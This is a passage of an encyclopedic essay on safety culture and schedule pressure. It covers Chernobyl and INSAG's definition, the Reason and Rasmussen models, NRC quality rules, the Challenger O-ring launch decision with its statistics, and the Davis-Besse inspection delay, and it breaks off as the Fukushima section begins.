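# Safety culture and the separation of engineering judgement from schedule pressure

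## Safety culture and independence from schedule: what the terms mean

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine whether safety gets the attention it needs when it conflicts with an organisation's other goals. The conflict usually comes from a deadline, a budget, a customer or a competitor. Schedule pressure is any push from these to decide sooner or accept less evidence. It matters most where a wrong decision can kill many people, as in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power. Some researchers have recently begun to study these issues at companies that build AI systems.

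Engineers in these industries are rarely ordered to do something dangerous. More often, a manager with a deadline asks whether they are sure, whether the last test is really necessary, or whether the problem can wait until the next shutdown. Most organisations have tried to protect engineers' answers by encouraging attitudes that make people feel able to say no, and by arranging the chain of command so that the person who judges safety does not report to the person who must meet the schedule.

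### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded after operators lost control of it during a test. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a review meeting in Vienna that August, and its panel of outside experts, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), wrote the summary report. According to the IAEA (1998), that report introduced the term "safety culture" to the nuclear industry. INSAG expanded on the term in 1988 but did not define it until 1991.

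Haste was part of the background to the accident. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe a Soviet leadership that demanded faster construction of nuclear plants and an industry that played down design flaws in order to comply. They write that the test started many hours late because nearby factories needed the electricity to meet production quotas. As a result, a late shift ran the test and did not recognise the state the reactor was in.

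INSAG's first account of the Chernobyl accident put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 the group revised it, gave much more weight to the reactor's design, and accepted that some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule in force at the time. On this wider view, weak safety culture extended beyond the control room. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, an article the aviation consultancy published for the thirtieth anniversary, also attributes it to designers, manufacturers, ministries and regulators.

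The revision also shows how much an accident inquiry depends on the evidence it can obtain. An inquiry is an official investigation meant to establish what happened and why, and to recommend changes. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can subpoena witnesses and records, and the chair of a British inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 can demand evidence, with criminal penalties for refusal. Neither can decide who is legally liable or force anyone to adopt its recommendations. The US Secretary of Transportation must answer the Board's recommendations within 90 days but may refuse them. A panel that a minister or agency head appoints without statutory powers usually has to rely on cooperation. The Vienna meeting was in a weaker position still, because its facts came mainly from the Soviet delegation. Inquiries are still the best record of how pressure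 reached particular engineers, but they make poor statistical evidence because they start from a disaster.

### What INSAG meant by it

The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4, defines safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" in organisations and individuals which makes it an "overriding priority" that nuclear plant safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Under this definition, attention should be in proportion to significance, so an organisation that treats every minor defect as an emergency also fails to meet it.

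INSAG added that such attitudes are intangible but have tangible signs, which an assessor should use to test the attitudes themselves. Many of the signs it listed concern schedule. An operator's safety policy should make clear that safety overrides, if necessary, "the demands of production or project schedules". Plants should have enough experienced staff to work without undue haste, and should not tie incentives to output alone. An assessor might ask whether staff follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available. In another example, a restart is delayed for safety reasons and staff grow concerned about the delay, and the manager's conversation with them shows the plant's real priority.

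INSAG expected everyone in the industry to read this and reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added a long appendix of questions for self-examination. The questions help an honest organisation more than a complacent one, and they did not settle what the term meant. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, acknowledges that no universal definition exists and lists several competing ones, from "the way we do things around here" to a shared understanding of the world's hazards. The IAEA has kept its own definition but broadened its scope. The original covered nuclear plants, while the 2016 version, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, covers "protection and safety" in general.

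### Production against protection

A definition does not explain why an organisation that sincerely puts safety first can drift away from doing so. The two most influential explanations date from 1997.

James Reason, a British psychologist who by his own account became interested in organisational accidents because of Chernobyl, argued in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* that every hazardous enterprise has to produce something and protect people from the process of producing it. Production pays for protection, so an organisation that overdoes protection goes bankrupt, while one that neglects it for long enough has a catastrophe. Production has the advantage when the two compete, because managers can see it every day in tonnes, flights or megawatts. Successful protection shows up only as an absence of accidents, and a quiet year looks the same whether the defences are sound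 or the organisation has been lucky. After a long quiet spell, it therefore seems reasonable to trim the safety margins. Managers restore them for a while after a bad scare, then start trimming again.

Reason also pointed out that organisations often use an improvement in safety to increase output. His example is the miner's safety lamp of the early nineteenth century, which should have prevented explosions. Mine owners used it to send men into seams that had been too gassy to work, and explosions increased.

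In "Risk management in a dynamic society", the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pictured everyday work as a point moving inside a space with three edges. Beyond the first edge the organisation runs out of money, beyond the second the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third there is an accident. Management constantly pushes work away from the financial edge by asking for efficiency, while staff move it away from the workload edge by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements carry the work towards the third edge, even if nobody is reckless. Each shortcut makes sense to the person who takes it, and none has a visible effect on its own, because hazardous plants have several layers of defence and the other layers still hold.

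That last point separates Rasmussen's account from Reason's best-known idea, the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident gets through when the holes in successive layers of defence happen to line up. Kroll and colleagues object that the model treats failures as random. In Rasmussen's account, the same pressure for economy wears down all the layers at once, so they are likely to be weak at the same time. He thought that Chernobyl, the chemical disaster at Bhopal in 1984 and the capsize of a car ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987 all happened this way.

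Neither model is easy to test. They offer no unit for measuring the distance to the edge, and after an accident people can nearly always tell a story of drift. But the models do explain why the effect of urging people to be safe wears off. A safety campaign counteracts drift only while it lasts, whereas the pressure to economise is constant. Rasmussen preferred to make the edge visible to the people working near it and to teach them how to cope there.

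### Independence from cost and schedule

The structural remedy is older than the phrase "safety culture". It starts by distinguishing a programme, the part of an organisation that must deliver a product or mission on time and within budget, from the people who check its work. If the checkers report to the programme manager, the person who decides their pay and promotion also has a deadline to meet.

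US nuclear regulation covers independence from schedule in *Appendix B to Part 50*, the quality rule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, first published the appendix in June 1970, sixteen years before Chernobyl, and it has been amended several times since. The first of its eighteen criteria, on organisation, requires everyone who performs a quality assurance function to report to a level of management high enough to give them the authority and freedom they need, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". They must be free to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that the solutions have been carried out. Whoever is responsible for quality at a given site must have direct access to the managers they need to do that job.

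Later criteria apply the same principle to particular tasks. Someone other than the original designer must verify a design, someone other than the worker must inspect the work, and auditors must not have direct responsibility for the area they audit. A company may also set "hold points", where work must stop until the company's designated representative consents.

The appendix requires only "sufficient" independence. The checkers can be employees of the company they check, and the organisational structure can take various forms as long as the checkers have real authority. Criterion I gives quality staff the freedom to find and report problems, but does not expressly give them the power to stop work. Hold points come closer to that power, but the appendix has no general rule for when a company must use them. The rule therefore protects staff who report problems to senior management, but leaves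 open how senior managers, who have their own deadlines to meet, respond. INSAG gave similar advice in 1991, recommending that large organisations have independent internal units to watch over safety and report to senior managers.

Some reactor applicants may soon no longer have to follow Criterion I. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of reactor licensing, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, presented as a way to remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the proposal includes a streamlined set of quality criteria, Appendix T, which applicants who meet certain conditions could choose instead of Appendix B, which contains Criterion I. Appendix T would let them scale quality requirements to each component's contribution to risk, and would in some cases end the NRC's oversight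 of suppliers.

### Why a culture cannot be installed

INSAG's definition covers both attitudes and structures, but it helps to distinguish them. Culture is what people habitually do, and structure is who has the authority to do it. A company's organisation chart can be faultless even though its head of quality has learned never to object. At another company, engineers can speak freely to managers who have no duty to act on what they hear.

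Managers can change structure by decree much more easily than culture, which tempts them to treat culture as if it could be changed the same way. The sociologist Susan Silbey criticised this habit in a 2009 review of research on safety culture. Kroll and colleagues repeat her warning that engineers often treat culture as a kind of technology, like an operating system to be installed. In their own account, culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, and it affects which actions people regard as legitimate. It can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but the junior pilot's decision will stand only if the organisation has already chosen to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. Silbey also worried that talk of culture tends to place responsibility on the workers with the least power and to overlook the people who set budgets and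 deadlines.

Culture is still important, and Kroll and colleagues cite evidence that some kinds of team training improve safety. But the points above are a reason to be suspicious when a company responds to a failure by announcing a culture programme without changing any reporting lines.

### Waivers and the burden of proof

Both culture and structure affect what happens when something does not meet the requirements and the deadline is close. A waiver is recorded permission to proceed anyway. Every large engineering project needs waivers, because some requirements turn out to be stricter than necessary and some defects are harmless. Appendix B allows a company to accept a part that fails its specification if it reviews the part under a documented procedure. Who approves waivers matters, because managers who can waive their own programme's requirements will be most tempted to do so when it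 is late. The alternative is a technical authority, a person or office outside the programme that owns the technical requirements and alone may waive them.

The burden of proof determines what happens when nobody knows whether equipment is safe. Suppose a plant is due to restart tomorrow and the test of a backup pump is overdue. If the operators must show that the pump works, the missing test stops the restart, but if a worried engineer must show that the pump will fail, the plant starts anyway. Schedule pressure mostly works by cutting evidence short, so when the burden is on the doubters, every skipped test makes it easier to go ahead. Kroll and colleagues argue that what matters is whether an organisation has agreed in advance to treat a given concern as decisive, so that people do not have to argue the point each time. Without such an agreement, a manager can shift the burden in a single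 meeting by asking an engineer who has doubts to prove that the equipment will fail.

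## Challenger: how engineers came to have to prove that a launch was unsafe

The burden of proof shifted in this way during a telephone conference on 27 January 1986, the evening before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather because cold might stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice before midnight. The next morning a seal failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. The official inquiry was the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. Its June 1986 report reprints long passages of testimony from people on the call.

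### A late programme and a leaking joint

NASA had promised a cheap shuttle that would fly often. It once planned a launch every week. In 1985 it flew only nine missions but still projected 24 a year by 1990. According to the report's chapter on pressures on the system, technicians were taking parts from one orbiter to fly another because NASA had put off buying spares. Challenger's mission was also late. NASA first planned it for July 1985, later set a date of 22 January 1986, and then moved it four more times, to the 28th, according to *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006).

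In 1973 NASA's evaluators ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on the design and development of the shuttle's boosters, but it won the contract with the lowest price. Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. At every joint between the cases, two rubber O-rings had to hold in the burning gas, the second as a backup. Thiokol's designers had expected pressure to close the joint, but in a 1977 test it forced the joint open. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He drafted two more memos objecting to it, and investigators found no reply to either.

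In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint opened, and moved the joint to the category for parts whose failure alone would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Shuttle rules required a backup in such systems. NASA headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. Two officials told the Commission that NASA approved the waiver to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed it denied any connection between the two.

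### How the damage became acceptable

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches, but nobody reported this at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. When more damage appeared in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA accepted further erosion on the basis of that margin of about 5 per cent.

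Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, argued that this was not a margin. Engineers give a bridge a safety factor so that it can carry more than the expected load without damage. The ring was never supposed to erode, so the erosion meant that its designers did not understand the joint.

In April 1985 gas eroded 0.171 inches of a primary ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle. Thiokol's latest model had predicted at most 0.070 inches. This time the primary ring had never sealed, and gas had begun to erode the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, imposed a "launch constraint", which was supposed to remain until someone solved the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and senior officials outside Marshall did not know it existed.

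In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close its records of the O-ring problems while its engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, told the Commission why: "Because I was asked to do it." The request had come from Marshall. Mulloy testified that he rejected the closure, but that the tracking system's staff had entered it by mistake, so the launch constraint did not come up when NASA reviewed Challenger's readiness. The dates fit his explanation poorly, because the entry closing the problem is from 23 January, eight days after the top-level review, although an earlier entry had noted Thiokol's request.

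The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of a known fault the normalisation of deviance. Vaughan (2006), in a chapter of *NASA Cultures*, argues that each decision looked reasonable to the people who made it. Almost every part of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on some flight, so an anomaly did not stand out. Once engineers had accepted the first damage, they used it as a precedent for judging later damage. A flight with damage was often followed by one without, which made the problem look solved. Eventually erosion was so common that people took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted. She found the same pattern in NASA's handling of the foam debris that led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

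Feynman described the reasoning as "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return made managers think the next flight was less risky.

### The call on 27 January

Thiokol's engineers had reason to fear cold. On the coldest flight up to then, in January 1985, the O-rings were at 53°F, and hot gas blew past primary rings and left soot behind them. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this "blow-by" more likely. By the time the matter reached NASA headquarters, an 18-page briefing had been cut to a single chart that did not mention temperature. Later that year Thiokol tested how well a squeezed ring sprang back as the metal moved away from it. In flight, a ring had only a fraction of a second to seal. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered when the engineers stopped the test after ten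 minutes.

On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F at the planned launch time. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center, asked his company to prepare a recommendation and said it should come from engineering, not programme management. At 8:45 that evening, about three dozen people at Kennedy, Marshall and Thiokol's plant in Utah joined a call. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, explained that a cold O-ring would be harder and would fill the gap more slowly. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, then recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, because nobody had experience below that temperature.

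NASA's objections were partly technical. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Someone else pointed out that gas had also blown past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Mulloy argued that the backup ring would seal even if the primary was slow, and that no launch rule mentioned joint temperature. He said Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, and that it might keep NASA from flying until April. George Hardy, his counterpart in Marshall's engineering directorate, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. The Los Angeles Times article *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that NASA officials later explained that the engineers' data "didn't hold together".

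Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, had backed his engineers when Mulloy asked for his view. He now requested five minutes for a private discussion, and Thiokol muted its line for half an hour. By Boisjoly's account, Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, began by saying that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for delay, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers.

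When the line reopened at about 11 p.m., Kilminster said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. He said that a primary ring could withstand losing three times as much rubber as in the worst previous case, and that if it failed the backup would seal. Thiokol now recommended launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Mulloy and Hardy testified that they had heard nothing of the argument in Utah, so the new recommendation appeared to them to be the company's agreed position.

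Lund had spent years defending his company's hardware to Marshall, whose staff normally wanted proof that it was ready to fly. He told the Commission that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". He realised only days later that "the roles kind of switched", but Boisjoly noticed the change during the meeting. The 53°F recommendation had rested on a lack of evidence, which was enough while Thiokol had to show that launch was safe but became a weakness once it had to show that launch was dangerous.

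The reversal seems not to have been confined to one meeting, because another contractor faced the same demand the next morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, could not predict where the ice on the launch tower would go when the engines fired. One of its vice presidents told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly, but NASA went ahead with the launch. The Commission found that Rockwell had stated its position ambiguously and that ice did not cause the accident, but it criticised NASA for appearing to require a contractor to prove that launch was unsafe.

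### What the flight record contained

The discussion of temperature that evening covered only the flights with O-ring damage. Seven earlier flights had damage in the field joints, which crews assembled at the launch site. The O-ring temperatures on those flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which appear to show no pattern.

The undamaged flights supply the pattern. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights. On the 16 without damage to the field joints, the O-rings had all been at 66°F or above. The record therefore looks like this:

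| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

The people on the call needed to know how often damage occurred in cold weather, which they could work out only by counting the undamaged flights as well. A chart of damaged flights shows only the temperatures at which damage occurred. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest flights was 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. The Commission's figure of 20 warm flights includes one whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.

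All four cold flights came after February 1984, when Thiokol began testing the field joints for leaks at a higher air pressure, which could blow holes in the protective putty and let gas reach the rings. But the higher pressure alone does not explain the link between cold and damage. Among the 15 flights whose joints were tested at that pressure, damage occurred on all four cold ones and on only two of the eleven warmer ones.

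Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, worked out in 1989 what a fuller analysis of the same flights could have told NASA. They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. With *p* as the probability of heat damage to any one of the six primary field-joint rings, and *T* as the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their fitted equation was:

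log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × *T*

Each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12 per cent. At 31°F, the temperature of the joints when Challenger launched, the log-odds of damage are about 1.50, which gives a probability of 0.82.

| O-ring temperature | Chance of damage to each ring | Expected number of damaged rings, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 |
| 60°F | 14% | 0.8 |
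| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 |

Damage does not always lead to disaster, because the gas must also get past the primary ring and then the backup. After estimating the chances of those later steps, Dalal and his colleagues put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F at 13 per cent or more. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent. These figures are rough, because the later steps had hardly ever happened and the curve may be wrong at 31°F, which was 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. But the engineers' bench tests gave a physical reason to expect the trend to continue.

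### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers' presentation. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he pointed out that none of the 13 charts Thiokol sent to NASA plotted damage against temperature for every flight. He drew that graph himself. It showed damage clustered at the cold end and a forecast temperature for Challenger far below that of any earlier flight. He argued that nobody who saw it would have dared to launch.

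Boisjoly answered Tufte in a 2002 paper with the philosopher Wade Robison and two other colleagues. They wrote that Tufte's graph mixed O-ring temperatures for past flights with the forecast air temperature. It also combined several kinds of damage into one score, although the engineers were mainly worried about blow-by, which had happened in the field joints on only two flights, at 53°F and 75°F. They added that the engineers did not have temperatures for all the flights that night. They thought it was unfair to blame the people who had recommended against launching for failing to persuade those who overruled them.

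The reply is right about what the engineers were arguing, and the testimony supports it, since Boisjoly spoke mostly about how quickly the ring would seal. Tufte still has a point that the full record would have helped. When NASA objected that blow-by had also occurred at 75°F, Boisjoly could only answer that the soot had been much worse at 53°F. The Commission also faulted NASA and Thiokol for never analysing the full history.

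A better chart might still not have stopped the launch, because NASA was asking for proof that the motor would not work. Lund was looking for that proof, and even a perfect analysis of the flight record could not have given it to him. A 13 per cent risk of losing the shuttle is an overwhelming reason to wait for a warmer day, but it also means that the flight would probably have survived.

Feynman found that managers and engineers also disagreed about the shuttle's ordinary risk. In an appendix to the report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights and managers at about 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could expect to lose only one shuttle in nearly 300 years of daily launches. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68. Someone who believed the managers' figure would think that an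 engineer who could not quantify his worry was probably wrong.

### Did the managers knowingly take the risk?

Many people concluded that NASA's managers knew the danger and launched anyway to keep to the schedule. The Commission's findings partly support this view. It concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging and against its engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy's remark about April, Mason's remark about hats and the 1983 waiver also fit this view. Boisjoly said he felt management was under great pressure to launch, but the pressure he described came from the tone of NASA's questions. Mason told investigators that Marshall's comments had made little difference to him.

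Other evidence suggests that the managers were not knowingly gambling with the crew to save a day or two. NASA had called off the launch that day because of crosswinds. Mulloy had demanded a full history of the erosion a year earlier, and had imposed the launch constraint. Hardy refused in advance to launch over Thiokol's objection. It would be odd for managers taking such a gamble to keep accepting delays for other reasons. They would also have been risking the whole shuttle programme, which the accident grounded for more than two and a half years.

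Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers broke few rules and believed they were acting safely. She thinks schedule pressure had its effect years earlier. Political leaders gave NASA too little money for its ambitions, and what she calls a "culture of production" developed, in which people halted flights for obvious threats but not for ambiguous faults that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. By 1986 NASA had accepted erosion and justified it in writing, so a sudden request for a 53°F limit seemed anomalous. NASA also expected engineers to support their judgements with numbers, and Boisjoly had based his on soot and photographs.

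One episode from that night strongly supports her argument. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston's chain of command, and told him that heavy seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but did not mention the two-hour argument about the O-rings. The written launch criteria covered recovery weather but not joint temperature, and Mulloy still maintained before the Commission that the O-ring question had belonged at his own level.

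But Marshall had broken NASA's procedures by not reporting launch constraints to Aldrich's level. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, had recommended that afternoon that Reinartz warn Aldrich, and Reinartz testified that he had himself decided not to. The managers also departed from custom, since Lund and Boisjoly both said that the burden of proof had been the reverse of the usual one.

Not everyone had come to accept the fault. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that NASA could lose a flight, and in October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the stalled repair effort with the word "HELP!" The managers had justified flying with erosion by saying that each flight stayed within previous experience, but a launch at 31°F was plainly outside it. Vaughan's account explains well why erosion no longer frightened them, but it is less convincing on why they were willing to go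 beyond that experience. The immediate pressure of a launch date and a dissatisfied customer seems to have mattered more in that decision than she allows.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the managers knowingly gambled, replacing them could have solved the problem. If the acceptance of erosion had built up in the programme's records and habits, new managers would have inherited it, and NASA needed someone from outside the programme who was free to reject it.

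Nobody was there to play that part. In its chapter on the "silent safety program", the Commission noted with surprise that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. Nobody had thought to invite a safety or quality engineer to the call, and none sat on the team that managed the countdown. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director responsible for developing the hardware. Inviting a safety or quality engineer might not have been enough, since Marshall's own quality staff ran the tracking system that listed the O-ring problem as closed.

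## Davis-Besse, Fukushima and Nimrod: how safety work was postponed or hurried to save money

Thiokol's engineers had test results and flight records to support their case, but their managers overruled them. Schedule pressure can also interfere earlier, with the inspections, studies and hazard analyses that should produce such evidence. Managers set a budget and a deadline for this work, and they can postpone it until it costs less, or rush it to finish on time, without overruling anyone. An American power company postponed a reactor inspection in 2001, a Japanese one put off tsunami defences in 2008 while experts studied the threat, and in 2004 Britain's Ministry of Defence accepted a hazard analysis that its contractor had not finished.

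### Davis-Besse: an inspection that could wait

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant is near Toledo, Ohio. Its reactor sits in a steel vessel with a domed lid, and 69 tubes called nozzles pass through the lid to guide the rods that control the reactor. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel, so a thin stainless steel lining protects the underside of the lid.

In early 2001 engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks around some of its nozzles. If a crack went all the way round, the pressure inside the reactor could shoot the nozzle out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. On 3 August the NRC wrote to every American plant with this type of reactor. It recommended that the twelve most at risk inspect their nozzles by 31 December, which required shutting down. A company that wanted to wait could try to show that its plant would still meet the rules.

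The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, found in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2002) that the staff had chosen this date for practical reasons. Few crews and tools were available for the inspections, and five months gave companies time to fit them into planned shutdowns. One engineer told him that the date had "no magical technical basis".

FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor on 30 March 2002. It told the NRC that an extra shutdown a few months before a planned one would be expensive, might affect Ohio's winter electricity supply and would expose inspectors to more radiation. It offered photographs from earlier refuellings as evidence that the lid was sound, but the NRC's staff found them too poor to prove anything. The six other plants with the same basic design had all found cracks when they inspected, and on 19 November the staff wrote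 that Davis-Besse more than likely had cracks too.

By then every other high-risk plant had inspected its nozzles or agreed on a date to do so. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by 31 December, its lawyers found no legal objection, and on 21 November the draft went to the commissioners who head the agency.

The staff dropped the order within eight days. The commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be safe on 31 December but unsafe on 5 January. The staff had picked the date for convenience and had no good answer. Around 27 November a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the order and asked what the company could offer to make it unnecessary. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, the earliest date it said it could have new fuel. Until then it would run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F to slow any cracking, and take precautions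 in case a nozzle failed.

Between 12 and 16 NRC staff and managers met on 28 November to discuss the offer, and voted by a show of hands. Three wanted to issue the order. The manager in charge then asked the narrower question of whether a nozzle was likely to come out before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. The director responsible asked the three dissenters whether they could live with the result. They said they did not feel strongly enough to use the NRC's formal procedure for dissent, and he accepted FirstEnergy's date.

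The plant shut down on 16 February as agreed. Inspectors found cracks in five nozzles, none of them as serious as the NRC had allowed for. In March, during the repairs, workers found that acid leaking through a cracked nozzle had eaten a hole in the lid about five inches long, four to five inches wide and six inches deep. Nobody at the NRC had been looking for this kind of damage. Only the stainless lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back the reactor's cooling water at that spot. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

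### How much the owner's costs counted

The Inspector General concluded that "a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy had in large part driven the delay. He did not accuse the staff of breaking a rule. One of the NRC's official goals was to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden", and the director argued that the staff were right to consider a company's costs as long as safety came first. The Inspector General objected that this goal had defeated the purpose of the August letter, which was to get the riskiest plants inspected promptly. An official from his office later told the trade magazine ENR that the report did not conclude the staff had given cost too much weight.

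He also found that the NRC seemed to want "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would close a plant, although the law let it act whenever it lacked "reasonable assurance" of safety. Davis-Besse's licence did not allow any leak through the nozzles, and FirstEnergy itself had estimated that between one and nine were leaking. But nobody had seen a leak, and several NRC staff thought they could not order a shutdown unless someone had. NASA had asked Thiokol for the same kind of proof. One senior NRC official also worried about a long legal fight. FirstEnergy's president told the Inspector General that he would have shut the plant if the NRC had telephoned and asked him to.

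The commissioners rejected most of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), wrote that the staff had considered cost only after agreeing unanimously that there was no significant safety concern. He added that the August letter had always allowed for later inspections, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by a hole that nobody at the NRC had known about. The staff wrote down their reasons a year later, and he accepted that they should have done so at the time.

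Steven Long, a risk analyst who had helped bring risk calculations into the NRC's work, was one of the three dissenters, and he disputed the claim of unanimity. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (2003), he told the commissioners that managers had outnumbered technical reviewers at the meeting. In the first vote, the managers opposed the order and the reviewers supported it. In the second, he had agreed only that a nozzle was unlikely to come out in the next few weeks, which he did not consider the same as having no significant safety concern.

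Long objected mainly to the way the NRC had used risk figures. The agency justified the delay by calculating that 47 more days of operation added an acceptably small risk. But the plant had already run for 150 days between the August letter and the deadline, and the same calculation would not have justified those, so the NRC could not sensibly use it to defend 47 more.

He also worked out how much risk the NRC implicitly tolerated. It had never set a numerical limit for "adequate protection", but it took no action against plants with an estimated risk of reactor core damage above 1 in 10,000 a year, so its limit had to be higher than that. Long's figures imply that a nozzle coming out would lead to core damage about 3 times in 1,000. Across the 69 plants of this type, an average risk of 1 in 10,000 allows 0.0069 core-damage accidents a year, and dividing by 0.003 gives 2.3. Two plants a year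 could therefore lose a nozzle without pushing the average above 1 in 10,000, yet the NRC's regulations require an "extremely low probability" of such a rupture.

FirstEnergy's risk assessment also left out four of the 69 nozzles because it assumed that nozzles near the centre of the lid could not come out. Those four included the one that turned out to have a crack running around it and the two where acid had eaten into the lid. Long thought the NRC had used an unreliable model to argue that inspections were less urgent, when it needed inspections to build a reliable one.

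His criticism does not depend on the hole, because the NRC already knew in November 2001 that all six similar plants had cracks, that leaks at Davis-Besse were likely, and that its model was untested. Meserve was right that the NRC learned of the hole only later, and an agency official told Ideastream (2002), a public broadcaster in Cleveland, that the NRC would have closed the plant at once had it known about the hole. However, the GAO found that NRC inspectors at the plant had seen signs of leaks and corrosion without recognising their importance.

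FirstEnergy had less excuse. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Ideastream that as early as 1998 the boric acid crystals on the lid were so thick that workers could not see the metal. In its own report on the causes, as summarised by Nuclear Engineering International, the company admitted that it had missed chances to find the damage earlier. Consultants it later hired for a dispute with its insurer concluded that the large cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, according to the NRC. If so, the earlier warning signs would matter less, but the company was then trying to recover money on the claim.

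In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history. The following year FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information while arguing for the delay. Juries convicted two of the company's engineers of concealing information from the agency. When the NRC assessed the risks of the delay, it had relied on information, some of it false, from a company that stood to save money by waiting.

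The delay did not save FirstEnergy money. In the spring of 2002 its spokesman said a new lid would cost between $15 million and $20 million, including installation. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the repairs and replacement electricity cost the company about $600 million.

### Fukushima: a study instead of a wall

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated three years earlier that a tsunami of about the same height was possible.

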